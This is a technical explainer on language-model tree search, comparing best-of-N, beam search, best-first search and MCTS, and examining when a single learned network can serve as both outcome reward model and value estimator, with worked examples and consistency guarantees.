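# Using one model as both reward model and value estimator in language-model search

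## Search over text, and the reward and value it relies on

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Because it usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, the same prompt can lead to a good response on one run and a bad one on the next. Language-model search takes advantage of this variation by generating many candidate texts, scoring them, using more computation on those with high scores and returning one at the end. The model's weights stay fixed during the search. Researchers have used search mostly on tasks that take several steps, such as solving mathematics problems, programming and finding things on websites.

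Search over text needs a score for finished responses, and usually one for unfinished responses too. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, the quality of a finished response is called its reward, and how well an unfinished one is likely to turn out is called its value. Many systems get both scores from a single learned model, a shared scorer. Whether that is a good idea depends a lot on what the two scores are supposed to mean.

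### Text as a tree

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes search methods as different ways of allocating a compute budget over the same tree, which contains everything the model could write after a given prompt. The root is the prompt, and every node is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the text generated so far. Each branch adds more text, and each leaf is a finished response, which ends with a special end marker or at a length limit. The base policy is the language model that proposes the branches, before search changes its choices. The probability that it writes a response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens along the path.

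The designer chooses how much text each branch adds. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, used both single tokens and whole sentences. For grade-school mathematics, they let each node have up to 6 sentence-long branches and the tree up to 8 levels. For a task with no obvious steps, they branched on tokens, with up to 50 branches per node and 64 levels. Branching on sentences keeps the tree shallow, but no program can list every possible next sentence, so the search can consider only the few that the base policy proposes. Branching on tokens mostly avoids that problem but makes the tree much deeper.

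### Reward and value

Reward here means the true quality of a finished response, for instance 1 if the answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if not. Unfinished text receives no reward. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward as zero at every token before the end marker.

The value of a prefix is the reward that the base policy would get on average if it finished the response from there:

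$$V(\text{prefix}) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid \text{prefix}]$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, the value is the probability that the base policy reaches a correct answer. The value of a finished response equals its reward, because there are no continuations left to average over.

The direct way to estimate a prefix's value is to have the base policy complete it many times and average the rewards. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to a batch of sampled responses: if half of the responses that pass through a node are correct, the node gets a value of 0.5. Such estimates are noisy. With 16 completions and a true value of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.125, which is enough to put two similar prefixes in the wrong order. The estimates also take a lot of compute because every node needs its own completions, which is a large part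 of why developers train a model to predict the value instead.

The definition averages over the completions the base policy would write, which can be far from the best it could write. The optimal value of a prefix is the highest reward that any completion of it can reach. It is never lower than the value under the base policy, because a maximum is never lower than an average. The two values can also rank prefixes differently. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a construction where this happens. In a small version of it, a response consists of four digits, each 0 or 1, and the base policy picks each digit by a fair coin toss. A response that starts with 1 always earns 0.5. A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last two digits are both 0, and 0 otherwise.

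| Prefix | Its eight possible responses | Value under the base policy | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 and 0100 earn 1, the other six earn 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | all eight earn 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The value is higher for the prefix 1, which is the better choice if the search will commit to one prefix and take a single completion from it. The optimal value is higher for the prefix 0, which is the better choice if the search can draw many completions and recognise the best of them.

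Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, define the expected highest reward among N completions of a prefix. With N = 1 this is the ordinary value, and as N grows it approaches the optimal value. For the prefix 0 it is 1 − 0.75^N, which is 0.25 for one completion, about 0.44 for two and about 0.58 for three. For the prefix 1 it stays at 0.5, so the prefix 0 ranks higher once there are at least three completions. Hariri and colleagues point out that the value is the right score for a search that returns one completion of one prefix. When a search collects several finished responses and chooses among them, the worth of another completion depends on those already collected, and the value is only an approximation.

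Why use the base policy's value at all, then? Mainly because it is much easier to learn. Every sampled response, together with its reward, is a training example for an average, and Rohatgi and colleagues point out that nothing similar holds for the maximum. (Notation is a trap here. The symbol V* stands for the value under the base policy in the paper by Mudgal and colleagues, while Rohatgi and colleagues use it for the optimal value.)

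### Models that estimate the reward

The true reward is often unavailable during a search, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether finished responses were correct. Its labels are easy to produce, since a whole response can be labeled by comparing its answer with a known one. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a response. Its training labels record either whether the step is correct, which people have traditionally judged by hand, or how often the base policy reached a correct answer from that point. The same score from two PRMs can therefore measure different things.

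The literature also uses the word "verifier" loosely, for almost anything that scores candidates. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses the term for hand-written rules and symbolic programs as well as trained models.

### Four ways to search

The procedures below differ in when they use a score. The search score determines which prefixes to keep or extend, and the final score determines which finished response to choose.

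In **best-of-N**, the base policy writes N responses independently, a verifier scores each finished response, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. There is no search score. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, call it arguably the simplest and best-studied way to use extra computation. Its weakness is that a response that goes wrong in its first line still takes as much computation to finish as any other.

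**Step-level beam search** tries to save that computation by dropping weak prefixes early. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) runs it as follows.

1. Sample K first steps from the base policy and score each of these prefixes.
2. Keep the b prefixes with the highest scores.
3. Sample K/b next steps for each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to K, and score them all.
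4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the responses are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

With K = 20 and b = 5, for example, each survivor gets four continuations. The procedure scores prefixes at every round and finished responses at the end, and in this version both scores come from the same model. The last step can instead be a majority vote over the final answers, as in a variant included in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026).

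A search cannot recover a prefix it has dropped, so if it drops every prefix that leads to a correct response, later computation will not produce that response. Hariri and colleagues note that pruning is safe only with a test whose failure guarantees that *every* completion fails, and learned models generally don't provide that guarantee.

Perfect value estimates don't fix this either. In a 40-digit version of the digit example, a response starting with 0 earns 1 only if its last 20 digits are all 0, and a response starting with 1 earns about two millionths. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that beam search guided by the exact value discards every prefix that starts with 0, even if it keeps as many as 524,288 prefixes at a time, so it earns only the two millionths. A method that samples responses in proportion to their probability times their reward earns at least a third on average. The example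 is artificial, and in other cases beam search does better than sampling. But it shows that the value can be the wrong thing to maximise, which is a separate problem from estimating the value badly.

**Best-first search** is more forgiving, because it keeps the prefixes that it has not yet extended.

1. Take the prefix with the highest score out of the waiting list.
2. Sample several continuations of it and score them.
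3. Put the continuations on the list and start again.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) applies tree search to agents that act on websites. A second language model uses the task instruction and screenshots to estimate how likely the current state is to lead to success. The search can return to a branch that looked poor early on if there is enough budget left. The designer limits the depth of the tree, the number of branches per node and the total budget, and also sets a score at which the search may stop early. Nearly all the scores the search uses are for unfinished attempts, and a finished attempt matters only if the same estimate or a separate check selects it.

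Classical best-first methods such as A* are guaranteed to find the best solution if their estimate never overstates the remaining cost. In terms of reward, a prefix's score must never be lower than the best reward still reachable from it. The value under the base policy fails this condition whenever some completions are better than others. In the four-digit example, it scores the prefix 0 at 0.25, although a reward of 1 is still reachable.

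**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) keeps statistics on every node and revisits nodes many times. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). Each round of the search has four phases.

1. Selection: starting at the root, walk down the tree, at each node s choosing the branch a with the highest value of

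$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

2. Expansion: at the edge of the explored tree, sample new steps from the base policy.
3. Simulation: finish the response from there and score the result.
4. Backpropagation: use that score to update the average of every node on the path.

Q(s,a) is the average result so far of taking branch a. N(s) and N(s,a) count the visits to the node and to the branch, and the constant c sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1.25 and the search has visited a node 20 times. A branch with an average of 0.6 after 15 visits scores 0.60 + 0.56 = 1.16. A branch with an average of 0.4 after 5 visits scores 0.40 + 0.97 = 1.37, so the search tries the second branch next, despite its lower average.

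In this classical form, only finished responses are scored, and a prefix's value is the average score of the responses completed from it. The version popularized by the game-playing program AlphaZero skips the simulation and uses a value model to score the new prefix directly. Some searches combine the two approaches. *AIRL-S* (2025), for example, describes a search that completes each new node and then scores the completed text with a PRM. If a search has collected several finished responses after the last round, it chooses one by majority vote or by a final score.

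### Where the final reward comes from

In Go and chess, the reward and the value estimate come from different sources. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero's network to estimate the expected outcome of a game from any position, and the search uses that estimate to decide which moves to explore. When a game ends, the rules alone set the reward at −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. If the network overrates a position, the program may waste time on it or even lose the game, but the loss still goes into the training data with the correct label.

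Some language tasks have fairly reliable checks of the final result. A proof checker can test a finished proof, and a computer can run a program against tests. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search works best where such checks exist. In other tasks, the final reward has to come from a weaker source. Comparing an answer with a known solution works on a benchmark, but as Snell and colleagues say of their own setup, nobody has the solution when a user asks a new question. Hand-written rules also break easily. Venktesh and colleagues give the example of a rule that fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes".

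So the final score usually comes from a learned model, often the same one that guided the search. In *KARL* (2026), a report on agents that search for and combine information, a small language model learns to predict, at any point in an attempt, the probability that the attempt will succeed. The search uses this prediction to choose branches. After several searches, the same model scores each complete attempt, and best-of-N or a weighted vote uses that score as the outcome reward. Other designs separate the two roles. In twisted sequential Monte Carlo, one of the methods that *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* compares, an estimate of future success guides a population of partial responses, and a verifier evaluates them only once they are complete.

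Using one model to score both partial and finished responses is simpler and takes less compute, and it would lose nothing if the scores were perfect. But if they are imperfect, a prefix that the model overrates can grow into a finished response that it also overrates, and unlike in a game, no rules determine the true result. The question is when one learned model can still fill both roles, and how its errors in one affect the other.

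## How one network supplies both the reward and the value

The shared scorer is usually a language model modified to output a single number after each token instead of a probability for every possible next token. Developers train the model so that this number predicts whether the whole response will be correct. After the last token, this prediction estimates the reward, and after any earlier token it estimates the value.

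The design goes back to verifiers for finished responses. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a network to pick the best of 100 solutions to a grade-school mathematics problem. They compared a version that makes one prediction, after the last token, with a version that makes a prediction after every token, which they call a token-level value function. The token-level version learned more slowly at first but ended up picking better solutions, while the other soon began to overfit. They suggest that the extra predictions push the network to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. They used the predictions on prefixes to improve the final score, not to guide a search.

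### The training target

The recipe has four steps.

1. Sample many responses to each training problem from the base policy.
2. Label each response with its outcome, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not.
3. Copy that label to every position in the response.
4. Train the network to bring its output at each position close to the label.

Written as a loss, with f(s_t) for the network's score of the prefix s_t and r for the outcome of the response, step 4 minimises

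$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(s_t)-r\big)^2\right]$$

where the average runs over the sampled responses. Copying the label may look crude. A good first step gets the label 0 if the base policy makes a mistake later on, and a bad one gets a 1 if the base policy recovers. But the errors average out. Suppose that eight of the sampled responses begin with the same prefix and that five of them are correct. If the network gives this prefix the score v, the eight responses add 5(v − 1)² + 3v² to the loss, which is smallest at v = 5/8, the share of correct responses.

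More generally, for any prefix s,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-r)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(v-\mathbb{E}[r\mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r\mid s)$$

The second term does not depend on v, so the best score is the expected reward given the prefix, which is the prefix's value. Yu and colleagues prove this for labels of 0 and 1. For a finished response, the best score is the reward itself. The cross-entropy loss common in classification is minimized by the same score when the labels are 0 and 1.

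The proof assumes that the network can give each prefix any score and that each prefix is sampled enough times. In real training sets, almost every sampled prefix after the first step or two is unique, and its only label is a single 0 or 1. A network that memorised its training data would output those labels. The network's score for a long prefix is really an average over other prefixes that it treats as similar, and the quality of that average depends on how well the network generalises.

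Copying the final outcome is known as a Monte Carlo target. The alternative is a temporal-difference target, which uses the network's own score for the next prefix. Only the last target in the response is then the actual outcome. A method called TD(λ) mixes the two:

$$z_t = (1-\lambda)\,f(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, z_{t+1}$$

Here z_t is the target for the prefix s_t, and the target just before the end is the reward r. Setting λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo target, and λ = 0 gives the temporal-difference target. For example, if a prefix is two steps before the end of a wrong response and the network currently gives the next prefix 0.7, the Monte Carlo target is 0, the temporal-difference target is 0.7, and λ = 0.5 gives 0.35. The temporal-difference target is less noisy because a single unlucky ending has little effect on it, but it passes the network's current errors on to earlier prefixes. The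 temporal-difference target also directly trains the network for Bellman consistency, meaning that a prefix's score equals the average score of its next steps.

### TS-LLM, a search with one scorer

In TS-LLM, the tree-search system of Feng and colleagues, much of the search depends on one such network. For grade-school mathematics, the base policy was LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned on the task. The scorer started from the same model but had its own weights. To train the scorer, they sampled 100 responses per problem from each of three checkpoints of the base policy, removed duplicates and kept at most 51 responses per problem. They used Monte Carlo targets, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a score of 0.2 means an estimated 60% chance of success.

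Removing duplicates can change the fraction of samples that are correct, so the network's target was not exactly the value under the base policy. In an extreme case, if 60 of 100 samples are the same correct solution and the other 40 are all different and wrong, the base policy succeeds 60% of the time, but only one of the 41 distinct responses, or about 2%, is correct.

One problem in Feng and colleagues' paper makes the search easy to follow. A program has 60 downloads in its first month and three times as many in its second. In the third month, downloads fall by 30%. The total is 60 + 180 + 126 = 366. An easy mistake is to add the reduction, 54, instead of the 126 downloads that remain, which gives 294. The example below uses the system's AlphaZero-style search, with scores invented for illustration.

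1. Selection: the search walks down the tree much as in classical MCTS, but also favours branches that are likely under the base policy. The network's earlier scores enter through each branch's average.
2. Leaf evaluation: the walk reaches a new prefix, which ends by saying that the third month had 54 downloads. The network reads it and gives it 0.4. Nobody completes the response to check.
3. Backup: the search adds 0.4 to the running total of every node on the path. If the parent's only earlier visit produced a score of 0, its average is now 0.2.
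4. Finished responses: when the walk reaches the end of a response, a known reward would take over if there were one. Here there is none at test time, so the network's score at the last token goes into the averages.

After five such rounds, the search moves to the most-visited next step and cannot go back. Other versions of TS-LLM also use the scores to prune branches, either in a beam search or in a depth-first search that drops a fixed share of the lowest-scoring ones.

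The same network can then choose among the results of several searches. Suppose four finished responses give the answers 294, 366, 366 and 360, with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4. The ORM-Max rule returns the answer with the highest single score, 294. ORM-Vote first rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then adds them up for each answer. The totals are 1.0 for 294, 1.6 for 366 and 0 for 360, so it returns 366. Voting corrects the error here because the two moderately good scores for 366 add up to more than the inflated score for 294. It would not help if the network overrated every response containing the same mistake.

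### What exactly TS-LLM shares

Feng and colleagues are not entirely clear about whether the reward model and the value network are the same network. They describe a "shared value network and reward model", a single transformer with a scalar output at each position. But when they explain how to retrain the system on the results of its own searches, they list three networks: the policy, the value network and the outcome reward model (ORM).

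The value network and the ORM are most likely one set of weights. In the retraining experiments, Feng and colleagues write the two as a pair with a single parameter label and always replace both together. The documentation in a public copy of the code, *TS_LLM*, gives one training script for the "critic" (another name for a value network) and mentions one trained value network for download. It lists no separate script for an ORM. A second network would also be largely redundant, since the value network is already trained to predict the final reward at the last token. The list of three networks can be read as a list of three training objectives.

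In TS-LLM's main experiments, the base policy and the learned network have separate weights. In an experiment on following general instructions, the goal was to get a high score from an existing reward model, so that model scored the finished responses and the learned network scored only the prefixes.

The two roles can benefit unequally from more training data, even though they share weights. Feng and colleagues trained one scorer on 17 responses per problem and another on 50, all from the final checkpoint. The larger set raised the accuracy of guided beam search from 50.0% to 52.7%. When the scorer only weighted a vote among ten independently sampled responses, accuracy was 55.5% with the smaller set and 55.3% with the larger one. The extra data seems to have improved the scores of prefixes without measurably improving the final scores. Feng and colleagues also conclude that more varied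 data helps the ORM, but the 0.6-point gain was about as large as the variation between runs.

### Other ways to share a model

Researchers also use "one model for both" for several other arrangements, and in some of them a prefix's score means something different or has no defined meaning.

The simplest method is to apply a reward model trained only on finished text to prefixes. The network will output a number, but its training did not determine what that number should be for a prefix. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, point out that a lot of earlier work on guided generation used classifiers this way.

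A PRM trained on step correctness has a target for every prefix, but that target depends on the steps already taken, whereas the value depends on where they lead. The two can differ in the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. For the numbers 4, 8, 9 and 13, one of the responses that Feng and colleagues print starts with 8 + 13 = 21. The arithmetic is correct, so a step-correctness label would be 1. But no combination of the remaining 4, 9 and 21 makes 24, so the value is 0. Starting with 13 − 9 = 4 is also correct and leaves 4, 4 and 8, which give 4 × 4 + 8 = 24. A search guided by step correctness alone would not favor the second start over the first. This is why Yu and colleagues argue for outcome labels for guiding a search, even though step labels had done better for judging complete solutions.

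Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a value model alongside the language model, and developers usually discard the value model afterwards. Liu and colleagues keep it and use it in a Monte Carlo tree search called PPO-MCTS. The value model scores prefixes and the reward function from training scores finished text, so the search keeps the two roles separate. In their best-of-N baseline, however, the value model also chooses among finished responses.

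A PPO value is also on a different scale from the reward. PPO subtracts a penalty when the trained model departs from the original one, and its value model predicts the final reward minus the penalties still to come. If a prefix has an expected reward of 0.8 and the rest of the text will incur 0.5 in penalties on average, its value is 0.3. A finished response with a reward of 0.8 has no penalties still to come, so comparing its 0.8 with the prefix's 0.3 would make the prefix look much worse than it is. PPO-MCTS therefore includes the penalty for each token when it passes scores back up the tree.

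In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) train a single language model to solve problems and to check solutions. During reinforcement learning, their method, RL^V, also trains the model to answer "Yes" or "No" when shown a problem and a finished solution and asked whether the solution is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the solution's score. The same model is therefore both the base policy and the final scorer, but RL^V does not train it to score partial solutions.

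The verifier's scores aren't expected rewards, because its training data contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If 80% of the model's solutions are correct, a solution with no distinguishing features has an 80% chance of being right, but a verifier fitted to balanced data would give it 50%. This doesn't matter when ranking solutions to one problem, but it would in a search that compared the score with a value from another source.

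Sareen and colleagues also tried a PPO value model as a final scorer. Averaging its scores over all the tokens of a solution worked better than using the score at the last token. In theory the last score should be the best, since only it is based on the whole solution. But this holds only for a network that has reached the minimum of its loss, and this one evidently had not.

In AIRL-S, the scorer comes from a contest between two models. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, collect correct responses as a reference set and train a discriminator to tell them apart from the policy's current output, step by step. If D(s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a prefix s comes from the reference set, the reward for its latest step is

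$$\log\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}$$

The policy learns to earn high values of both this reward and the reward for correct answers, and the discriminator keeps adapting to the policy. No one has to label individual steps.

In the ideal case, this is closely related to regression onto an outcome, though it looks quite different. Suppose the reference set contains exactly the correct responses from the current policy, and the discriminator is perfect. By Bayes' rule, the reward is then the logarithm of V(s)/V(prompt), where V is the value under the current policy. If the policy solves a problem 40% of the time, a step that raises its chances to 60% scores log 1.5, or about 0.41, and one that lowers them to 20% scores about −0.69. Within one problem, the step with the highest score also has the highest value. In practice, the reference set also contains responses from earlier versions of the policy,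 so the match is only approximate.

At test time, Jin and colleagues use the same step scores to guide beam search and MCTS and then to choose the answer. The method scores each finished response by its lowest step score, then adds up the scores of all responses that give the same answer.

A language model can supply both the reward and the value without further training if a developer asks it to rate its own partial work. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, note that much earlier work on tree search prompted one off-the-shelf model to propose steps and to evaluate them. Their own method improves on the ratings without using true rewards. The value model rates each possible next state, and the highest rating becomes the training target for the current state. This resembles a temporal-difference target, except that it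 uses the maximum over next states, whereas the value under the base policy would be an average. The training data also includes no real final outcomes, so it can't correct the original ratings if they favour a certain kind of failed attempt.

Some designs use separate models for the reward and the value. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (2024) uses three critics in one tree search: a value function, a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model (ORM).

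### What sharing saves

The largest saving is in training data. One batch of sampled responses, with one label each, trains the model for both roles. Estimating the values separately, with 16 completions from every prefix of an eight-step response, would require 128 more completions per training response. These labels are also useful outside search. In *Direct Value Optimization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) train a value model with the same squared-error loss, then use its scores as targets for training the language model.

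Sharing one model also saves memory. A scorer with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, and a separate reward model of the same size would take up another 14. Sharing also saves computation at the end of the search, because the model scores a finished response in the same forward pass (one run of the text through the network) that it would use to score any other node. A separate reward model would have to process the whole response from the beginning.

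The scorer can also be merged with the base policy. The model already processes the prefix to generate text, and a small extra output layer can turn the stored results into a score. Feng and colleagues found that merging cut the time needed to score one node's children from 1.03 to 0.12 seconds when the branches were sentences, and from 2.02 to 0.07 seconds when they were tokens. In the Game of 24, the merged model solved about as many problems as separate models did (64.1% against 63.3% with the AlphaZero-style search, and 63.0% against 64.8% with beam search). But the merged model more often broke the rules by writing more steps than permitted, and without search its responses were more than twice as long.

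How much the two tasks interfere depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Sareen and colleagues varied the weight of the checking task in RL^V. With GRPO, raising the weight improved the model's accuracy as a verifier from about 50% to 80% but reduced its accuracy at solving problems from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, verification improved by a similar amount, and problem-solving was best at an intermediate weight. The resulting verifier was about as accurate as a separate one trained on the same data.

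## The condition that makes one model sound in both roles

The value of a finished response equals its reward, so the true value function gives exact scores in both roles. But a learned scorer only approximates that function, and its scores for prefixes may be inconsistent with its scores for the full responses that begin with them.

They fit if the scorer is Bellman consistent, so that every prefix s scores the average of its next steps a under the base policy π:

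$$f(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,f(s,a)$$

Suppose prefix A is equally likely to lead to a finished response scored 0.9 or one scored 0.3, and prefix B always leads to one scored 0.5. A consistent scorer would give A the average, 0.6, and B 0.5. If the scorer gives A 0.4 instead, a search that keeps only the higher-scoring prefix drops A and ends with a response scored 0.5, even though the same scorer's ratings of A's finished responses average 0.6. This mistake can be detected without knowing the true rewards.

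If the formula holds at every prefix, applying it repeatedly until each branch ends shows that a prefix's score is the average final score of everything the base policy might write from there. The final scores therefore determine all the others. In a small tree, a program could compute the earlier scores by starting at the leaves and working back. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) proves similarly that a single backward pass over the token positions yields every prefix's score for a wider family of scores, which can also raise the base policy's probabilities to a power.

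A language model's tree is too big for that, so developers train the prefix scores instead. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that scores learned by regression on outcomes won't necessarily be consistent.

### Stepwise sampling

Rohatgi and colleagues show what a search gains from consistent scores when it samples responses instead of looking for the highest score. The search aims to return each response with a probability proportional to its probability under the base policy times its reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the same as drawing responses from the base policy until one is correct.

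Sampling whole responses can take far too long. If a response has 20 steps and the base policy has a 50% chance of ruining it at each one, only about one response in a million is correct. The stepwise method instead chooses each step with probability proportional to π(a | s) f(s,a). With exact values, it needs about two tries per step in this case, or about 40 in total.

The example with A and B shows why the scores need to be consistent. Suppose the base policy starts with A or B with equal probability, and the final scores are the rewards.

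| Finished response | Base probability | Final score | Target probability | Stepwise, if A scores 0.6 | Stepwise, if A scores 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response from A | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Second response from A | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Response from B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

At each prefix, the method divides by the weighted average score of the next steps so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the scores are consistent, this average equals the prefix's own score, which was in the numerator one step earlier. The two cancel, and only the final score and a constant remain. If the scores are inconsistent, each prefix leaves a factor equal to its score divided by the average score of its next steps, and these factors multiply over a long response. For A this factor is 0.4/0.6, so both responses from A get two thirds of the weight they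 should have relative to B.

Rohatgi and colleagues turn this into a guarantee, their Proposition G.4. Suppose that the scorer is consistent and that every score is within a factor κ of the true value, above or below. Then the total-variation distance between the method's output and the target, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of responses, is at most

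$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$$

Here ε is the sampling error that arises when there are too many possible next steps to list, and more computation makes it as small as desired. For κ = 1.01, the second term is about 0.14, so the chance of a correct answer, for example, would be off by at most 14 percentage points plus ε, regardless of the number of steps in the response. Without consistency, the second term in the corresponding bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

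The proof begins by treating the scorer's own final scores as the true reward. A consistent scorer is the exact value function for that reward, so stepwise sampling draws from the corresponding target distribution. Each final score differs from the true reward by at most a factor κ, and the constants that make the probabilities add up to 1 differ by at most another κ. A response's probability under this target is therefore within a factor κ² of its probability under the true reward's target, however long the response is. Pinsker's inequality then gives the bound. The bound is loose, since two distributions whose probabilities are always within a factor κ² of each other have a total-variation distance of at most (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1), which is about 0.01 for κ = 1.01.

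The comparison uses only the scores of finished responses. If those scores are within a factor κ of the true rewards, a consistent scorer's prefix scores are also within a factor κ of the true expected rewards, because they are averages of the final scores. A developer with a consistent scorer therefore only has to get the final scores right.

Even that condition can be hard to meet. If the true reward is 0, a score of 0.001 is off by an infinite factor. One way to avoid this is to replace the reward r with exp(r/β), where a smaller β favours high rewards more strongly. An error of δ in the reward then becomes a factor of κ = exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1, staying within κ = 1.01 allows an error of only about 0.001.

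### Scores that are consistent by construction

Consistency can also come from the way a developer builds the score. Take the base policy π and a tuned version of it, π̃. Give the prompt any positive score, and at each step multiply by the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$f(s,a)=f(s)\,\frac{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Researchers call this score an implicit value function. Suppose a prefix has a score of 0.4 and two possible next steps. The base policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios of tuned to base probability are 0.75 and 2. Multiplying the prefix's score by each ratio gives next scores of 0.3 and 0.8, and their average under the base policy is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The average equals the prefix's score for any two models because the base policy's probabilities cancel and the tuned model's add up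 to 1.

Stepwise sampling with these scores amounts to sampling from the tuned model, so it has no advantage over running that model directly. The scores are useful in other kinds of search or for steering a different model. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), for example, uses log-probability ratios in a Monte Carlo tree search designed to let weaker models guide a stronger one. But the ratios average to 1 only under the policy in their denominator. If a stronger model gave the two steps in the example equal probability, the next scores would average 0.55 instead of 0.4, and the scores would no longer be consistent for the model generating the text.

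Preference tuning produces a suitable pair of models as a by-product. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, without first training a reward model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that one can read the tuned model as a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning gives the expected future reward of taking an action in a state. Here the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If all the reward comes at the end, adding up the log ratios over the tokens of a prefix gives

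$$\beta\sum_{i}\log\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_{i-1})}{\pi(a_i\mid s_{i-1})}=V_\beta(s)-V_\beta(\text{prompt}),\qquad V_\beta(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\big]$$

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the original policy. The expectation is over the original policy's completions.

V_β is a "soft" value, which gives extra weight to the best completions. For a prefix whose completions earn 1 or 0 with equal chance, the ordinary value is 0.5, while V_β is about 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.97 for β = 0.05. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the summed log ratio lies between the average and the highest final score of the completions, approaching the average as β grows and the highest as β shrinks. They also show that any outcome reward model whose score is a log ratio of this kind provides scores for prefixes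 too, whether or not it was trained with DPO.

The averaging formula holds for exp(V_β/β), not for V_β itself. This matters for a search that averages scores, as MCTS does. In the example with β = 0.05, the prefix would score 0.97, but its finished responses would average 0.5. The search would lower its estimate of the branch as it explored further, even if every score were exactly right.

Yuan and colleagues trained such models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight responses each, using only the correctness of the final answers. In best-of-N, these models did better than a PRM trained on sampled completions of each step, with less than 1/38 of the training data. This is good evidence that the method can rank finished responses, but the experiment did not use the scores to guide a search. Yuan and colleagues also found that they could sometimes leave out the reference model (the denominator)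 with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the proof of consistency depends on the denominator, so the guarantee does not hold without it.

Rohatgi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that implicit value functions guide individual steps better than explicit ones, which developers train directly to score prefixes. They suggest consistency as the reason, but note that implicit ones may be harder to learn. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) uses both kinds.

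### A consistent score can still be wrong

A scorer that gives every text 0.5 is perfectly consistent but useless. A more harmful one might give 0.9 to every response to the downloads problem that makes the common mistake of counting 54 downloads in the third month. If it also scored prefixes by how likely they were to lead to that mistake, it would satisfy the formula at every step and reliably steer the search towards the wrong answer. That answer would then get a high final score, because the same faulty scorer assigns it.

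Rafailov and colleagues point out that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true even of a badly trained model, because the reward can be whatever makes the model's choices optimal. Consistency therefore shows only that the prefix scores fit the final scores. Showing that the final scores are accurate requires separate evidence.

### Sampling and maximising

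Proposition G.4 is about sampling from a reweighted distribution. It doesn't show that a search should always take the highest-scoring step, and a search that does so can choose badly even when the values are exact.

Suppose that one in ten completions of prefix C has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, while every completion of prefix D has a reward of 0.2. C therefore has a value of 0.1 and D has a value of 0.2. A greedy search picks D and gets a reward of 0.2. If the base policy gives the two prefixes equal probability, stepwise sampling picks C a third of the time. After picking C, it samples only completions with a reward of 1, because the others have a score of 0. Its average reward is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.47.

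The 40-digit example from Rohatgi and colleagues, where beam search does much worse than sampling, works the same way. The value of starting with 1 is exactly twice the value of starting with 0. Beam search always favors the option with the higher value, but sampling starts with 0 a third of the time, and the scores then rule out every continuation that would end without the reward.

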